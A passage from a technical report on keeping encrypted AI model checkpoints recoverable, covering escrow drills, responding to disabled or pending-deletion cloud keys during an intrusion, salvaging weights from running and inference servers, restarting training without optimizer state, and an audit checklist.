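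Once a year, the holders recover a data key using only the escrow. An outsider picks the date and the checkpoint, and declares one or two holders unreachable. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the holders who sat out one year should take part in the next.

The NCSC advises companies to arrange a way to access their backups even if all their own systems are unavailable, such as a passphrase that the company stores on paper and its backup provider checks by phone. The holders should therefore start the drill without company laptops, email or sign-in. The NCSC also suggests printing a master key as text or a QR code and storing it in a safe. If a developer does this, someone has to scan the printout or type it in during the drill, under the same precautions as in a key ceremony, because a single photograph of it would reveal the key.

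The rebuild passes if the recovered data key decrypts a piece of the chosen checkpoint, the hash matches, and the holders finish within the plan's time limit. If they combine shares on a computer, that computer must be offline, and the operator must wipe it afterward.

### Responding to a disabled key or a pending deletion

NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, from 2016, says a recovery plan should name at least two managers who can activate it. It also calls for a way to communicate outside the organization's systems, which skilled intruders often monitor. For example, Storm-0501 had access to its victim's Microsoft Teams.

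If there is time, the team should respond in this order:

1. Keep running machines on. They may hold the only usable data keys. The team turns off automatic restarts, repairs, scaling and software updates.
2. Remove the intruder's access, including any back doors, and copy the logs somewhere the intruder can't reach.
3. Cancel the deletion, or re-import the key material if someone removed it.
4. Enable the key, if the provider leaves it disabled.
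5. Confirm decryption with the test file and then with a piece of a real checkpoint.
6. Re-wrap the data keys under a new wrapping key in an account the intruder never controlled.
7. Investigate fully how it happened.

The time step 1 gains depends on the cloud provider. On AWS, attached volumes keep working, as they do during an outage. Google Cloud says it does nothing by default when a key is revoked. If the owner has chosen automatic shutdown, the machine stops within seven hours, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*. On Azure, Microsoft warns that virtual machines shut down automatically if someone disables or deletes the customer's key to their disks, and that reads and writes generally start failing after one hour.

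#### Why the order matters

While a key is awaiting deletion, nobody can use it, including an intruder who has copied the encrypted files. If the team enables the key while the intruder still has permission to use it, the intruder may be able to decrypt those copies.

Cancelling the deletion is less dangerous, since AWS and Google Cloud leave the key disabled, but it alerts the intruder that someone has noticed. NIST warns that starting recovery too early can prompt the intruder to change tactics. Here, the intruder might delete the wrapped data keys or remove imported key material, neither of which has a waiting period. NIST wants responders to have a basic idea of the intruder's goals, and high confidence about how the intruder keeps getting in, before recovery starts in earnest, but it accepts that a threat to destroy data may force them to act on less information.

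Restoring the key first is right when there is no intruder. If the person named in the log confirms by phone that the request was a mistake, and nothing else in the log looks wrong, the team can cancel the deletion and enable the key at once. If there is an intruder but the key is about to be destroyed, the team should still cancel the deletion first, then leave the key disabled until the intruder is gone. This may take an extra step on Azure, because Microsoft describes recovering a key in Managed HSM as a single action. The team should assume that the key works as soon as it is recovered, and remove other people's permission to use it beforehand.

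A stalled training run is a weaker reason to hurry. A job that is still running can save checkpoints under a new wrapping key in a clean account without touching the old one. If the job has crashed, waiting costs $720,000 a day for this report's example cluster, and managers have to weigh that against the risk of theft.

Re-wrapping comes before the full investigation because it takes seconds, while the investigation may take weeks. An intruder may have left behind an easily overlooked right to use the old key, such as an AWS grant, which doesn't appear in the key's policy.

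### A seven-day deletion, found on Tuesday

Suppose someone requests the deletion of an AWS wrapping key at 18:00 on Friday, with a 7-day waiting period. The key protects 40 archived models and no live run, and nobody has set up alarms or daily tests. An engineer notices at 09:00 on Tuesday, 87 hours into the waiting period, with 81 hours left.

| Time | Hours left | If it was a mistake | If an intruder still has access |
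|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 09:00 | 81 | Phone whoever made the request, cancel it, enable the key, run the test file | Stop automatic restarts, copy the logs, switch to outside phones, check that responders can still cancel |
| Wednesday 09:00 | 57 | Restore one whole archive and remove the permission that allowed the mistake | Trace the intruder's accounts and back doors, and check other keys, backups and wrapped data keys |
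| Thursday 18:00 | 24 | Nothing urgent remains | Remove all known access at once and cancel the deletion, even if the search is unfinished |
| Friday 18:00 | 0 | Nothing urgent remains | If nobody has cancelled, AWS may destroy the key at any moment |

The Thursday deadline leaves a spare day in case something goes wrong. If the intruder has removed the responders' permission to cancel the key's deletion, the responders should contact AWS Support on Tuesday, because regaining access may take days. AWS's DescribeKey operation shows the exact deadline.

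If the intruder still has access after Thursday's clean-up and requests deletion again, the responders can cancel it again, provided they still have permission to do so. They should keep the key disabled in the meantime, even for weeks, because access to archived models isn't urgent.

During the same days, the team can copy whatever running machines still hold, in case the cancellation fails. The copies should go only to an environment the intruder has never reached, because an intruder with access could steal the collected weights from one place.

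A daily test at 06:00 would have failed on Saturday, leaving the team 156 hours, almost twice as many as it had on Tuesday.

### What can be saved after destruction

Once a key is gone, the team should first look for another copy of it, such as a surviving multi-Region replica or, on Google Cloud, the original imported key material. On AWS, imported material can't restore a deleted symmetric key, but the owner of an imported public-key pair can load the original pair into a new KMS key or use the private key outside AWS. Checkpoints are therefore still recoverable if a training job wrapped their data keys under such a public key during an outage.

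AWS also warns that backups of a CloudHSM cluster, a group of HSMs that a customer runs in AWS, may still contain the material of a deleted KMS key. For symmetric keys, such a backup is unlikely to help, because the material alone can't unwrap the old data keys.

#### Running processes and attached volumes

A running process may hold unencrypted data keys, which can decrypt only the checkpoints they encrypted. Extracting them from memory by hand is slow and could crash the process. A developer can add a command in advance that wraps every data key in memory under a recovery public key built into the software. An intruder who ran the command could not use the wrapped keys, because the private key is kept offline.

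The team can recover the files from an attached volume, but not its key. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* explains that the plaintext data key exists only in the volatile memory of one hardware card in the host. The team therefore has to copy the files to a volume under a different key while the machine is running. Snapshots don't help, because Google Cloud doesn't allow them for a disk whose key has been revoked, and an AWS snapshot uses the same key as its volume.

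On Azure, the team may have only the first hour after someone disables or deletes the key to copy data. At 1 GB per second, it could copy 3.6 TB in that time, which is enough for the weights but not for the full 14 TB. The machines will shut down long before a normal waiting period ends.

#### Inference servers

If the lost model is still in service, the inference servers that run it for users hold its weights in memory. In the running example, the team can recover the 2 TB of weights from these servers, but not the optimizer state. The team takes one complete set of servers out of service without restarting it, and writes the weights to storage, encrypted under a new key.

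A 2 TB transfer out of the inference servers looks just like theft to the security team, and good controls should block it. The developer therefore needs an exception procedure that requires two people's approval, and should test it before an emergency, because loosening the controls during a suspected intrusion would be much riskier.

The servers may also hold a lower-precision copy of the model. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes converting about 94% of a model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 for serving, which cut its size from 63.5 GB to 32 GB. A similar conversion in the running example would leave only about 1 TB to recover. That copy would work as before for users, but nobody could restore the discarded precision. Models in service have also usually had further training since the checkpoint, and a retired model may not be on any server.

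### Resuming training without the optimizer state

Experiments that discarded the optimizer state had more hopeful results than two papers on saving checkpoints would suggest. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls the state essential to a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that leaving it out can cause large spikes when training resumes.

The largest example is *K2-Horizon*. After 210,000 steps on its 375-billion-parameter model, the K2 Team deliberately discarded the optimizer state and continued from the weights alone for another 240,000 steps. The team raised the learning rate from almost zero back to its peak over the first 1,000 of these. They rolled back 11 times in the second phase, compared with 29 in the first, so the restart did no obvious harm to stability. Whether the model lost any quality is unclear, because the team changed the training data at the same time. The loss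 averaged 0.88 just before the restart, 1.10 just after and 0.98 at the end, but losses on different data aren't comparable.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) made a cleaner comparison with a model about a thousandth of the size. Two copies of a 405-million-parameter model continued training on new data, one with its old optimizer state and one without. Their losses differed slightly at first but were about the same after 40 billion tokens. The old state fades quickly anyway, because with the usual setting of 0.95 for the slower of the optimizer's two running averages, less than 1% of the old value remains after 90 steps.

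*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) found that, in a 31-million-parameter model, a run with a fresh optimizer did better over 2,500 steps than one that kept its optimizer state. But the fresh run also had a new learning-rate schedule, which may explain the difference. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) periodically resets both averages to clear stale values stored at low precision.

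The spikes have a known cause that engineers can avoid. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. It changes the weight by the learning rate times *m*/√*v*. If both averages restart at zero, the first gradient *g* gives, with Adam's standard settings,

m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g².

Adam normally corrects for this at the start of training, using a counter of steps taken. If the restart keeps the old counter, Adam applies almost no correction, and the first change is 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) gives this as a plausible explanation for the jumps in loss that followed resets of part of the state. Resetting the counter too reduces the first change to the learning rate itself. That is still large for a change based on a single noisy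 gradient, so the learning rate should start near zero, as the K2 Team's did.

Restarting from saved weights costs little compared with retraining. The K2 Team's 1,000 steps were 0.22% of its run, and the same share of the running example's $43.2 million is $96,000. If the key is destroyed on day 60 and the cluster then crashes, but a test server still holds the weights from day 57, the developer loses three days of training, worth $2.16 million, plus the $96,000. If the restart took ten times as long to settle, the total would be about $3.1 million, or 7% of the cost of starting over. None of these experiments restarted from an 8-bit serving copy, so a developer with no better copy should first test such a restart on a small share of the cluster.

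### A checklist for auditors

The guidance for NIST's control on key loss, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-12(1) Availability*, mentions escrow but not testing. Tarleton State University's *SC-12* goes slightly further by making key recovery part of business continuity planning. A developer could formally satisfy either with escrow shares that nobody has ever used, so an auditor should ask for recovery test results and system records as well as written policies.

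| What should be true | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| The team knows which key and version opens each checkpoint | An inventory less than three months old; the auditor picks five checkpoints and traces each one |
| Every wrapping key passes a daily test in every region | The last 90 days of results, and the response time to a deliberate failure |
| Checkpoints open without the first region | Timed restore records with matching hashes, and network logs showing that the block worked |
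| Each archived model has passed a restore in the past year | A dated list covering all of them, including failures and repairs |
| The real holders can use the escrow | Signed records of the last two rebuilds, showing that every holder took part in at least one |
| Someone can cancel a deletion at any hour | The on-call roster, and a timed test on a disposable key outside working hours |
| Waiting periods are as long as the developer intends | Settings exported from the cloud service for every key |
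| No single administrator can destroy an archive key | A refused attempt on a test key with the same rules |
| An intruder in the main environment can't reach the second copy | Access lists for both environments with no administrator in common, and failed sign-in tests |
| The response plan works without company systems | An offline copy, and a call to each emergency number during the audit |
| Staff can stop automatic restarts quickly | A demonstration on a few machines |
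| Staff can recover weights from inference servers safely | A two-person approval procedure, a test record, and the precision of the serving copy |
| Drills leave no plaintext behind | Wipe records and access logs for every machine used |
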